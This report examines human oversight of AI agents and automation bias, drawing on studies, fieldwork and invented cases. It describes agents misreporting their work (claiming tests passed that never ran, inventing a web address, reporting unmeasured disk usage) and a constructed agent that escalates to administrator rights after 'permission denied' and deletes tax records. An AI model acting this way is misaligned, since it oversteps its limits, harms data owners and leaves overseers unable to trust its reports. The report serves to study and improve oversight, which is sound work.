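# Human review of AI agent actions and the effect of automation bias

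## What reviewers of AI agents check, and what automation bias means

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Agents write software and increasingly operate it, and the usual safeguard is a person who approves what the agent is about to do or checks what it has done. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants, and so to check it less or follow it when it is wrong. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. It matters for agents because a reviewer who simply accepts the agent's account of its own work provides hardly any independent check.

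### One coding run

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to stop an online shop from sending newsletters to people who have closed their accounts. The agent searches the project and finds the job that sends the mail each night. It proposes to leave closed accounts out of the recipient list, clear some leftover rows from the test database, and add a test. The developer agrees. The agent edits two files, then asks to run a command that deletes rows, with the description "clean up test data". The developer allows it. The tests pass, and the agent submits the change with a short summary.

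The delete command mistakenly used the address of the live database. The new filter keeps only accounts marked "active", so it will also stop mail to the shop's oldest customers, who have nothing in that field. The tests passed because the test data contains no such customer. The faulty filter is a silent defect, an error in an agent's work that passes the visible checks.

The developer's first chance to notice anything was plan approval, when a person accepts the proposed work before it starts. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the manual page on approvals in the coding agent Claude Code, describes a planning mode in which the agent ordinarily reads files and writes a plan but cannot edit the source code until the user accepts. One way of accepting also lets software handle later approvals, so a single keystroke can approve both the plan and the routine steps after it. The shop's plan was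 fine. It named the test database and did not mention an "active" field.

The permission prompt came next. This is a request for a person to approve one tool call, an action the agent takes through a tool, such as a shell command or a file edit, before it runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network access. Only at this point could anyone have saved the rows, and the address on the screen contained the evidence. Terminal sessions now start by default with an automated check instead, in which a model or rule approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would surely include changes to the shop's live database.

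The developer can read the trace, the step-by-step account of the run shown to reviewers, while the agent works or afterwards. The log is the stored record of the run. Software can build a trace from the log, and a reviewer can check the trace against it. Vendors don't always distinguish the two terms. GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, uses "session logs" for both in its Copilot coding agent. But the trace and the log can differ considerably. GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026) explains that when Copilot delegates part of a task to a helper agent, the viewer collapses the helper's activity by default, and a reader has to expand it to see the full output. If a helper had run the delete command, the log would contain it, but most readers of the trace would never see it.

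Session logs also include the tools the agent used and what GitHub's *Using the Copilot coding agent logs* calls its "internal monologue". The monologue is easy to overrate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. The commands and their results are better evidence, but there are a lot of them. Mitchell and colleagues describe an overseer who must follow the tools an agent selects, the arguments it passes to them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other components, which arrive faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

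The finished change usually arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes submitted for review before anyone merges it into the project. The shop's pull request contains the faulty filter, which a reviewer who knows about the old accounts could spot. It does not show the deletion, which happened in a database and left the code unchanged, so a reviewer needs the log to see it. GitHub announced in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) that each commit (a saved set of changes) by its agent now carries a permanent link to the full session logs, for use in code review or a later audit. An auditor with such a link would find the command and its address, but only after the rows had been deleted.

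### Automation bias and its neighbours

Concern about automation bias is older than the term. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) dealt mainly with industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left an operator to monitor the rest. Vigilance studies had already shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, and operators do not monitor equipment well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to force attention by making the operator keep a written log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that a plant installs the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator,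 who can then judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named the problem "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on automated aids for pilots. They argued that people save effort by using the aid's signals as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Automation*, the final report to NASA on part of that research, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result. A commission error is following an automated system's wrong output, as the developer did who read "clean up test data" and allowed a command with the live address in it. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as the developer does who merges the filter because the agent's summary mentioned no concerns.

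Omission and commission errors are harder to tell apart with agents than in a cockpit, because a warning light is either on or off, whereas an agent nearly always writes something. If the summary had included the sentence "no other accounts are affected", the developer's failure to spot the filter would count as a commission error, even though the code and the lapse of attention would be the same.

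Complacency means paying too little attention to an automated system, whether or not it makes a mistake. A developer who answers messages while the agent works and glances at the trace every ten minutes is complacent even if the run contains no mistakes. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated separately. They found that complacency appeared in both experts and novices when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention, and that simple practice did not remove it. They concluded that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes and is not just a faulty rule of thumb for making decisions.

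Habituation is a decline in scrutiny after many similar, mostly harmless requests. A developer might approve the delete command with little scrutiny if it was the fortieth prompt of the afternoon and the first thirty-nine were requests to list files and run tests. Anthropic cites the concern that manual review "can become habitual" as one reason for replacing prompts with an automated check. Habituation does not require any special trust in machines, since a developer could approve forty requests from a colleague in the same way. A drop in attention over a session is therefore not, by itself, evidence of automation bias.

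Relying on an agent is often right. If a separate build server has run the tests, the developer doesn't need to rerun them by hand. Reliance is justified when the available evidence supports it, though it can still lead to a bad outcome. Researchers often use a cruder definition that lets them count cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, any reviewer who lets a defect through has over-relied, even if nobody could have detected it.

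*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) adds the stricter condition that evidence against the system's output must have been accessible. Evidence is accessible if a person with the expertise of that role could have recognised it with proper effort, but not if reaching it would have taken unreasonable work. By this test, the delete command is a fair candidate for automation bias because the prompt displayed the address. The filter is harder to classify because a developer who had worked on the shop for years should perhaps have thought of the old accounts, while a new arrival could not have.

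Jovchevski and colleagues also divide the bias in two. In the weak form, a person never looks at the contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person sees it and follows the system anyway. For example, the developer reads the live address, feels briefly uneasy, and decides that the agent must be right. One objection is that this may be rational, since someone who is unsure of their own judgement and has seen the agent get things right a hundred times has some reason to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust fits a system depends on how capable the system is, and a person's self-doubt does not change that. They give the example of a loan officer who defers to an AI score while knowing that its data underrepresent applicants with irregular income. The example works because the officer has a specific reason to doubt this particular score. It is less helpful for judging a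 developer who has only a vague unease to weigh against a long run of good results.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of errors or dangerous actions that the reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer stops. The table below is an invented example in which three reviewers each answer 1,000 permission prompts, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 acceptable.

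| Reviewer (invented) | Dangerous requests stopped, of 20 | Acceptable requests stopped, of 980 | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Share of all requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 24 | 80% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Ben | 2 | 38 | 10% | 3.9% | 96% |
| Carla | 19 | 490 | 95% | 50% | 49% |

Ana and Ben approve the same share of requests, but Ana stops eight times as many dangerous ones. A high approval rate can therefore come from careful review or from hardly any review. Carla catches the largest share of dangerous requests, but she also blocks half of the agent's legitimate work, which few employers would tolerate for long.

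Of the 40 requests Ana stops, 24 are harmless. When dangerous requests are rare, even a good reviewer's objections are mostly false alarms, which is discouraging and may well be one cause of habituation. The catch rate is also hard to know outside an experiment, because nobody has counted how many of the thousand requests were dangerous. Researchers avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves.

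### What a study has to compare

Ben's 10% could have several causes. The dangerous commands may have been hard to recognise, he may not know the command line well, or he may have had four seconds for each prompt. To attribute missed errors to automation bias, a study has to show that comparable people would have caught more of the same errors without the automated system, or without believing that the work came from one. For example, if reviewers who receive an agent's summary miss 60% of the planted defects and reviewers who receive only the code miss 55% (these numbers are also invented), the summary accounts for five percentage points. Difficulty, skill and haste account for the rest, so a headline about reviewers missing 60% of an agent's errors would be true but quite misleading.

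Skitka ran a comparison of this kind with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button at each of 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always correct. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The unaided group caught nearly all of them, so the aided group's misses were not due to difficult events or a lack of skill.

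Skitka's comparison shows firmly that the aid caused the misses, but it is less clear that the students were being unreasonable, and so whether this was a bias. The aid announced 94 events in 100, so watching the gauges less closely was arguably sensible, and the aided group responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 against 84. But they tracked the target no better than the other group and reported putting in just as much effort, so any attention the aid saved had no apparent benefit.

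*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers do not measure over-reliance directly and check only whether a person and AI together outperform the person alone. This comparison can miss over-reliance. Skitka's aided students had a clearly better overall score than the unaided students, but missed more than thirteen times as many of the unannounced events.

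Commission errors are harder to assess because a person without an aid has no wrong instruction to follow. Skitka's students followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong directives, but the study had no baseline for that figure. Researchers can instead compare the aid with an older source of guidance. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a simulated engine fire, used by Mosier and co-workers, in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Of the pilots with that checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

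A study can also keep the advice the same and change only its label, which isolates the effect of the source. Comparing people with and without an aid doesn't isolate it, because an agent's summary could mislead people just as much if a colleague had written it. In a trust game by Klingbeil and co-workers, also described by Jovchevski and colleagues, some participants had judged on their own that another player was very likely to refuse cooperation. Of these participants, 6% cooperated in the control group and 44% did so after advice labelled as AI-generated. The label "expert" made no significant difference.

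In a third design, people judge first and see the AI's answer later. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had pathology experts assess the same images alone and then, after a two-week gap, with AI help. They counted as automation bias only the cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement (about 7%). Even this strict definition may capture other effects, since people also drift towards any figure they have just seen, a tendency called anchoring, and advice from a human could have the same effect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first judgement already agrees with the AI's, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the AI. Code reviewers seldom have a first judgement, because the agent's version of the code is the first one they see.

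Time is the hardest thing to hold constant. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, because an operator who had no chance to check is overloaded rather than biased. But Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency specifically when several tasks competed for attention, so the two are hard to separate. Agents make this harder because they produce so much. If a team adopts an agent, doubles the amount of code it reviews and then misses more defects, the extra volume may explain the whole increase. A fair comparison gives both groups the same amount of material and the same time to read it.

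## How people review agents at work: interviews and fieldwork

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents. Most writing on human oversight of AI instead sets out what reviewers ought to do. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Nearly all of the developers used agents for their jobs at least several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, partly because confidentiality agreements made people at other firms hesitant to talk.

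Interviews can show what people do with an agent and why they think it sensible, but not how many errors they miss, because people can't report defects they never noticed. The 17 interviewees were also heavy users at well-funded firms, so their habits may be better than average, though they admitted to skimming a lot.

### Four forms of oversight

Dhanorkar and colleagues sort the answers into four categories: control set in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards. These categories partly reflect their questions, which covered the time before, during and after a run.

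Control set in advance means limiting an agent before giving it a task. One developer keeps a deny list of things the agent must never delete. Another keeps improving a file of standing instructions that explains the project to the agent. Others leave the default settings alone, and one had no say because another team had set up the agent. Several felt they had little control over what an agent then did. A major advantage of such limits is that they don't depend on anyone's attention. In the online shop, a rule against deleting from the live database would have saved the rows even if the developer was barely paying attention.

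In joint planning, the developer and the agent agree on an approach before the agent starts. Developers question the draft plan, for example by asking why it needs two classes, and break the work into pieces small enough to test separately. When the plan keeps getting the task wrong, one developer eventually writes the few crucial lines by hand. Developers find it hard to judge how much to spell out. A developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent writes code that stops at T, but the developer wanted a general setting for how long to stop.

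Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the rest only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the tasks were small. On production software, developers usually handed over jobs that the agent finished within a minute or so, which left little point in watching. They relied instead on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway was also unreliable. One developer stops the agent, rewrites the prompt and starts again. Someone who expects to do that has even less reason to watch.

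Some of this is now out of date. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly run several agents at once, typically three. They had started doing so to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting, but they missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. Much of this monitoring involves working out which agent needs attention, which is different from judging whether its commands are right. When 16 developers tried a dashboard built for managing several agents, they finished more work but did not feel significantly more in control.

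Observation is a useful check on self-reports. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents for about 40 minutes on their own tasks. They identified seven stages of supervision, including waiting, which is separate from monitoring and review. In public Reddit discussions, they also found developers handing some of the supervision to other agents.

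The interviewed developers talked more about reviewing an agent's work afterwards than about any other form of review. They compare the changed files with the old ones, start with the most important parts, run the tests, and sometimes ask another model to judge the result. They review more carefully when the stakes are higher. One developer reads and approves every line that goes into a larger system, because colleagues rely on the developer to know exactly how the code works. Another is happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Several found agents' code slow to review because they had not written it, and one spent quite a while on a change about as small as a font size. Developers also have to review the code again after each correction, since the agent may have changed other things too.

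### Four shortcuts

With this much to read, developers take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, though at first one of them considered them risky and another saw them as ways of coping. The right description depends on the task. The failures below are hypothetical, but none requires an unusual agent or a lazy developer.

**A reviewer may rely on the plan instead of checking the work.** One developer reads the plan and the end result, and said, "I don't care what it does in between." That is reasonable when any departure from the plan would be obvious, for example when the plan is to rename a function and the list of changed files is short. It fails when the agent meets an obstacle and does something else. Suppose a developer approves a sound plan to speed up a shop's product search by adding a database index. The index takes too long to build, so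 the agent abandons it and stores search results for an hour instead. Search is now fast, as promised, but customers can find and order items that sold out forty minutes ago.

**Passing tests don't prove that code is correct.** Test results are better evidence than a plan because they come from running the code. They are strongest when the tests existed before the agent started and the change should not alter what the program does. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests fully captured what the designers wanted. That is hard to guarantee, especially when the agent also writes the tests. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over £50, meaning the amount the customer pays, but the agent takes it to mean the price before vouchers. It writes code on that basis and a test that expects free delivery for a £55 basket with a £10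 voucher, so the test passes. According to *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, require one agent to write the code and another to define the tests. This helps, but both agents could still misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way.

Some developers rely on a quick look to review an agent's code. Before submitting it, one skims the method signatures, the lines that name each function and its inputs, and queries any that seem unnecessary. Another has the agent draw a diagram of how data moves through a large pull request. Quick checks like these are good at finding something missing or out of place, but much worse at finding a wrong value in the right place. For example, an agent might add a refund function that correctly takes an order and an amount, but compares the amount with the original price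 and ignores earlier refunds. The signature would look right, yet a customer could claim the full price twice. A diagram won't help much either if the agent that drew it misunderstood the code.

**Some developers trust the agent when they are working with unfamiliar tools.** One who had never used a particular library said, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". This is fine for a throwaway prototype, or where a compiler or a worked example in the documentation would expose a mistake. But Go programs can crash when two parts running at the same time write to the same table in memory without a lock. Someone who knows Go would look for the lock, while a newcomer might find the code readable, test the feature alone, and miss a crash that happens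 when many people use it at once. One developer gives two agents the same prompt and feels safer when they agree, which gives some protection against a random error but little against a mistake that both models make.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias in this last habit. The missing lock meets Jovchevski and colleagues' test of accessible evidence only if the role called for someone who knows Go. It may be more useful to say that the team gave the review to someone who could not do it. The same person would probably have deferred to a colleague who knew Go, and the interviews contain no comparison that could separate trust in machines from deference to anyone who seems knowledgeable. One developer even claimed to review an agent's additions to old, tangled code more strictly than a person's, which is some evidence against greater trust in machines.

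### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

Researchers in a laboratory can examine an agent's work directly, whereas interviews depend on what people remember and choose to tell. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team runs an agent on a task and then examines its outputs, traces and logs. The paper divides oversight into three categories: auditing after the run, real-time monitoring, and steering, which combines control in advance with joint planning. These resemble the categories in the interview study, as one would expect, since Passi co-wrote both.

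The clearest case for auditing came from an analysis of fruit fly movement. The laboratory had filmed the flies while a small light turned on and off, and software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame. The agent had to average the speeds for each fly, then across the flies, to compare movement with the light on and off. It produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted tolerance, so it passed. When the team checked the agent's method, they found that it had duplicated one heavily labelled fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, Ryo, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

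The shortcut about passing tests has therefore failed in practice as well as in invented shops. The same method could easily give a wrong answer for another set of flies. The team noticed the problem because the purpose of their project was to examine agents' methods. A biologist who only wanted the averages would have received correct numbers and had little reason to look further.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air, and Ryo monitored its work by looking at a plot. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so the two lines showing leg position should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, a scientist can see within seconds, without reading the agent's trace, that an earlier step went wrong. This check is also quick, but a biologist chose what to look for. Ryo described an error that it can still miss. Python counts from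 zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible.

Steering led to a debate about how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that the longer version might "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt made it generate more text, which cost more. Someone using an agent for real work has no reason to mind being given the method, since they want the right answer wherever it comes from. But writing everything down takes time, and at some point it takes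 more time than the agent saves.

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight. People must know enough about what the system can do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button only helps someone who can tell when to press it. Passi and Singh argue that builders still concentrate on intervention, since a confirmation prompt is often easier to make than a usable account of what an agent has done. The conditions are plausible, but Passi and Singh did not measure whether meeting them helps reviewers catch more errors. They also want employers to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, which becomes urgent once agents work on live systems.

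### Who can stop an agent in operations

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account from operational work. It covers 14 months at a university's security operations centre, where analysts decide whether alerts are real intrusions. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts as analysts and built an agent that gathers evidence on an alert and drafts the report. More experienced analysts could use it during the last four months. The agent has read-only access, so it cannot close a ticket, disable an account or change a system, and nothing happens until an analyst signs the report.

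The analysts hardly used the agent at first, putting only three tickets through it in the first four weeks. Its drafts described lookup results in words, and an analyst could not tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the lookup. The researchers then made the software attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. In the last four weeks of the count, analysts used the agent for almost half of all tickets, although the report layout also improved during that time.

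A screenshot of an agent's lookup proves that the lookup happened, but not that the agent interpreted the result correctly. In one case, an alert mentioned a known piece of malware in its background notes. The agent looked the malware up and then reported it as though it were on the machine in question. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine, but it would not have revealed the agent's mistake.

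Analysts reused at least some of the draft's text in 98 of 108 tickets, but agreed with its verdict in only 72 and struck out its recommended action in 34, so they were evidently not approving drafts automatically. They often had information the agent lacked. For instance, the agent's assessment of a series of alerts about one kind of network tunnel was uncertain, but the analysts knew that students at a university often set up such tunnels. In another ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The draft did not distinguish this address from the real findings, and the analyst caught the error only by asking where the address came from.

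Banstola and colleagues take that catch as a sign that the analysts stayed vigilant. But no independent analyst rechecked the tickets, so we don't know how many other fabrications got through. The analysts may also have missed attacks, which would be harder to see. The agent called 38 alerts benign, and the analysts agreed every time. The agent may have been right every time, since most alerts are harmless. But a missed attack would be in this group, and an analyst who reads "benign" at the top of a well-illustrated report has little reason to search further. Missing an attack this way would be an omission error. The analysts corrected some of the agent's more alarming reports, but that is not evidence that they would have caught an attack it had called benign.

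Google allows agents to change live systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe one such agent, AI Operator, which responds to alerts, investigates the cause and chooses a remedy. For critical operations, an engineer must accept the remedy first, but in minor incidents the agent acts alone. Separate software checks each action and requires approval for an automatic action if the risk looks high. Engineers can also redirect an investigation at any step. A "Red Button" lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act alone.

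Few reviewers can have more power to stop an agent than these engineers, so they seem to meet Passi and Singh's conditions of control and intervention. It is less clear that they meet the knowledge condition. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that do not scale, and expect engineers to spend their time designing limits instead. But the agent hands over any incident whose cause it cannot find, so engineers would get the hardest cases with the least practice. The paper is Google's own account, and it includes figures for faster recovery from incidents but none for how often engineers reject a remedy. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also predict fatigue and "rubber-stamping" in code review if people try to read every line as the volume quadruples.

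Many engineers would let AI do less without approval than Google does. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) surveyed 101 developers about infrastructure and operations. They wanted AI to help find the cause of an incident, but a person to approve any change to production, including a rollback to an earlier version.

Reviewing an agent's proposals can also become a low priority. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) followed eight on-call engineers while an agent proposed changes to their runbooks, the written instructions for handling incidents. The engineers reviewed the proposals as pull requests and made the final decision. But their employer expected documentation updates without enforcing them, and active incidents came first. If a busy engineer approves a wrong instruction without checking it carefully, the mistake does no harm until another engineer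 follows the instruction, perhaps weeks later.

Banks involve people at different stages of an agent's work. At BNY, an agent corrects faulty addresses on cross-border payments and submits each corrected payment for a person to review, according to Microsoft's *The Making of a Frontier Firm*, which is a customer story and so not a neutral source. At UBS, an adviser first settles a transaction with the client, and agents can then make the trade and transfer the money, according to Cyprus Mail's *Major banks accelerate adoption of autonomous agentic AI* (2026). The adviser decides before the agent fills in the details, so that decision doesn't protect against a wrong account number.

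Bankers have begun to worry about how well such reviews work. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank, told American Banker in *Another potential AI problem* that the output has become so good that "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should". In a survey the article cites, 34% of 230 US bank professionals chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, making it the most common answer. The survey measured concern, not how many errors their reviewers miss.

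BNY tracks its reviewers' decisions on a supervisors' dashboard that includes approval outcomes. At one point, reviewers were sending back some of the payment agent's responses. The team concluded that the responses were not wrong and that the reviewers had "ingrained habits" from the old way of working. The team may well have been right, but the only way to know is to check each rejected item. If managers treat rejections as a habit and train reviewers out of it, reviewers may catch fewer real errors as well as raise fewer false alarms, and the dashboard will show both changes simply as more approvals.

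## Reading an agent's trace to find errors

Someone has to go back through the run to find out whether a reviewer's decision was right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft that operates a web browser. Its trace lists the plan and every action, along with summaries and screenshots.

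In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Putting a pizza in an online basket went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. Listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site went wrong in five of ten, mostly because the agent never scrolled through the appetiser section. The hardest task was working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In each failure, the agent made a mistake and the participant didn't correct it.

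In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket in the browser held only two. This is a good candidate for automation bias by Jovchevski and colleagues' test, because the contrary evidence was visible to the participant.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed odd. Reviewing this way can miss errors that produce a normal-looking answer, such as a basket with two items or a plausible sum of money.

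### Six checks on the aquarium answer

A reviewer can do better by following a fixed routine. The reviewer restates the requirements, lists the agent's assumptions, compares each claim with a tool result and that result with the actual state of the system, looks for what the agent did not do, and checks that it stayed within scope. This routine is based more on common sense than on testing, but each check corresponds to an error that occurs in real runs.

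The aquarium question was how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save over four visits in a year by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Suppose one such run ends with the answer $191, based on a $40 adult ticket, a guessed $30 youth ticket and a $249 Family pass. The ticket prices are invented, but the pass prices and rules are the aquarium's own from late 2026.

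It helps to restate the requirements before looking at the answer. The family needs the yearly cost with passes and with tickets, and the difference between them. Seattle Aquarium's *Plan Your Visit* lists reduced prices for ages 4 to 12 and free entry for younger children, so the two-year-old needs neither a ticket nor a pass. The question doesn't specify which days the family will visit or whether they live in Washington state. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, also begins with the purpose of the analysis and the context of the task, including the agent's prompts and tools.

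The reviewer should write down how the agent filled the gaps in the question. The agent assumed a youth price and used one price for all four visits, but prices depend on the date and may rise as it approaches, according to Seattle Aquarium's *Plan Ahead Pricing*. Three participants noticed that prices varied and wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. The family may be happy with some of these choices, but until they decide, the reviewer has no single right answer to check against.

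The routine covers assumptions early because they are hard to find later. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or hundreds of steps in which a single early decision leads to the failure. *TrajAudit* (2026) tests a tool that looks for the decisive error in failed coding runs. The tool does worse when the error is implicit in an early plan. It then often picks the later step where the flaw first becomes visible. A person who reads from the top until something looks wrong will probably make the same mistake, which is one argument for tools that point reviewers to hidden decisions.

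Next, the reviewer matches each claim to the tool result behind it. The $191 depends on three prices. The trace contains pages showing the adult price and the price of the pass, but none showing a youth ticket at $30.

Unsupported claims also occur in coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with their logged actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and reports referred to about 9% of the actions on average. Most of that gap is unavoidable, because a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. Some individual claims are more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported that it had created a pull request, but its only logged actions were inspecting an automated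 build and reading files.

When an agent claims an outcome, such as a fixed bug, the reviewer should look for the action that verified it. A report that matches the agent's plan is weak evidence that the agent did the work. Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps, and the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

A model used to match claims to the log can overcount the claims that have support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model for claims that simple rules could not match, then checked 99 of them by hand. The model classified 66 as supported by the log, but they found support for only 36.

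A tool result can also be wrong or out of date, so the reviewer compares it with the actual state of the system. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that a flight is booked, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the family, this means checking the aquarium's own ticket page for the days they plan to visit. One participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website and remarked that this rather defeated the point, but then said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

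Omissions are harder to find because the trace lists only what the agent did. In this run the agent never compared the Family pass with the others. According to Seattle Aquarium's *Membership*, a Dual pass for two adults costs $149, and every pass lets its holders bring two guests per visit at half price. The five-year-old could come as a guest. If a youth ticket costs y dollars, the year would cost 149 + 4 × y/2 = 149 + 2y dollars, which is less than $249 if a youth ticket costs less than $50. At $30 the family would pay $209 and save $231, so the agent's answer is $40 too low even if it guessed the youth price correctly. A family with a Seattle or King County library card might save even more, since Seattle Aquarium's *Hours, Discounts, Groups* mentions free admission vouchers for cardholders.

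Nothing in the trace would prompt a reviewer to think of the Dual pass. In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, every participant complained at least once that the agent was not thorough enough. One admitted to "sort of trusting the model is doing this complete search" because they could only check individual facts.

Finally, the reviewer checks whether the agent stayed within its task. The agent's job was to answer a question, so it should only have read pages. If it had also bought the Family pass, the family could not have undone the purchase, because the aquarium does not refund memberships.

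### A constructed operations case: freeing disk space

Scope matters much more when an agent can change a live system. In this constructed case, an online shop's order server is using 470 GB of its 500 GB disk, or 94%. An engineer tells an agent to bring usage below 80% without interrupting the order service.

The agent lists the largest items on the disk. It finds a 60 GB file of debugging messages from the order service and a 30 GB folder named "export_tmp". It deletes the file. Its first attempt to delete the folder fails with the error "permission denied", so it repeats the command with administrator rights and succeeds. It checks the status of the order service and reports to the engineer, who compares the report with the log and the server.

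| Claim in the agent's report | Evidence in the log | What the engineer finds on the server |
|---|---|---|
| "Removed 90 GB of old messages and temporary files" | Two successful delete commands and a list of sizes | Both items are gone, but the folder held the finance team's tax records |
| "Disk usage is now 76%" | None, because the agent subtracted 90 GB from 470 GB and did not measure again | 440 GB in use, or 88% |
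| "The order service is running normally" | A status check with the result "active" | The service is running and a test order goes through |

The agent's answer is wrong even though its arithmetic is right. On Linux, deleting a file does not free its space while a running program still has the file open. The order service was still writing to the debugging file, so those 60 GB will stay in use until the service closes the file, for example when it restarts. Anyone who reads only the commands will see two successful deletions and no errors after the second attempt, but a single measurement of the disk shows that the agent missed its target.

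The engineer also required the agent to keep anything that someone still needed, though nobody wrote this down. The agent assumed that "tmp" in a folder's name meant the contents were disposable. It never opened the folder, asked who owned it or looked for a backup. It also never asked why the debugging file had grown to 60 GB. If somebody left detailed debugging switched on, the disk will soon fill up again.

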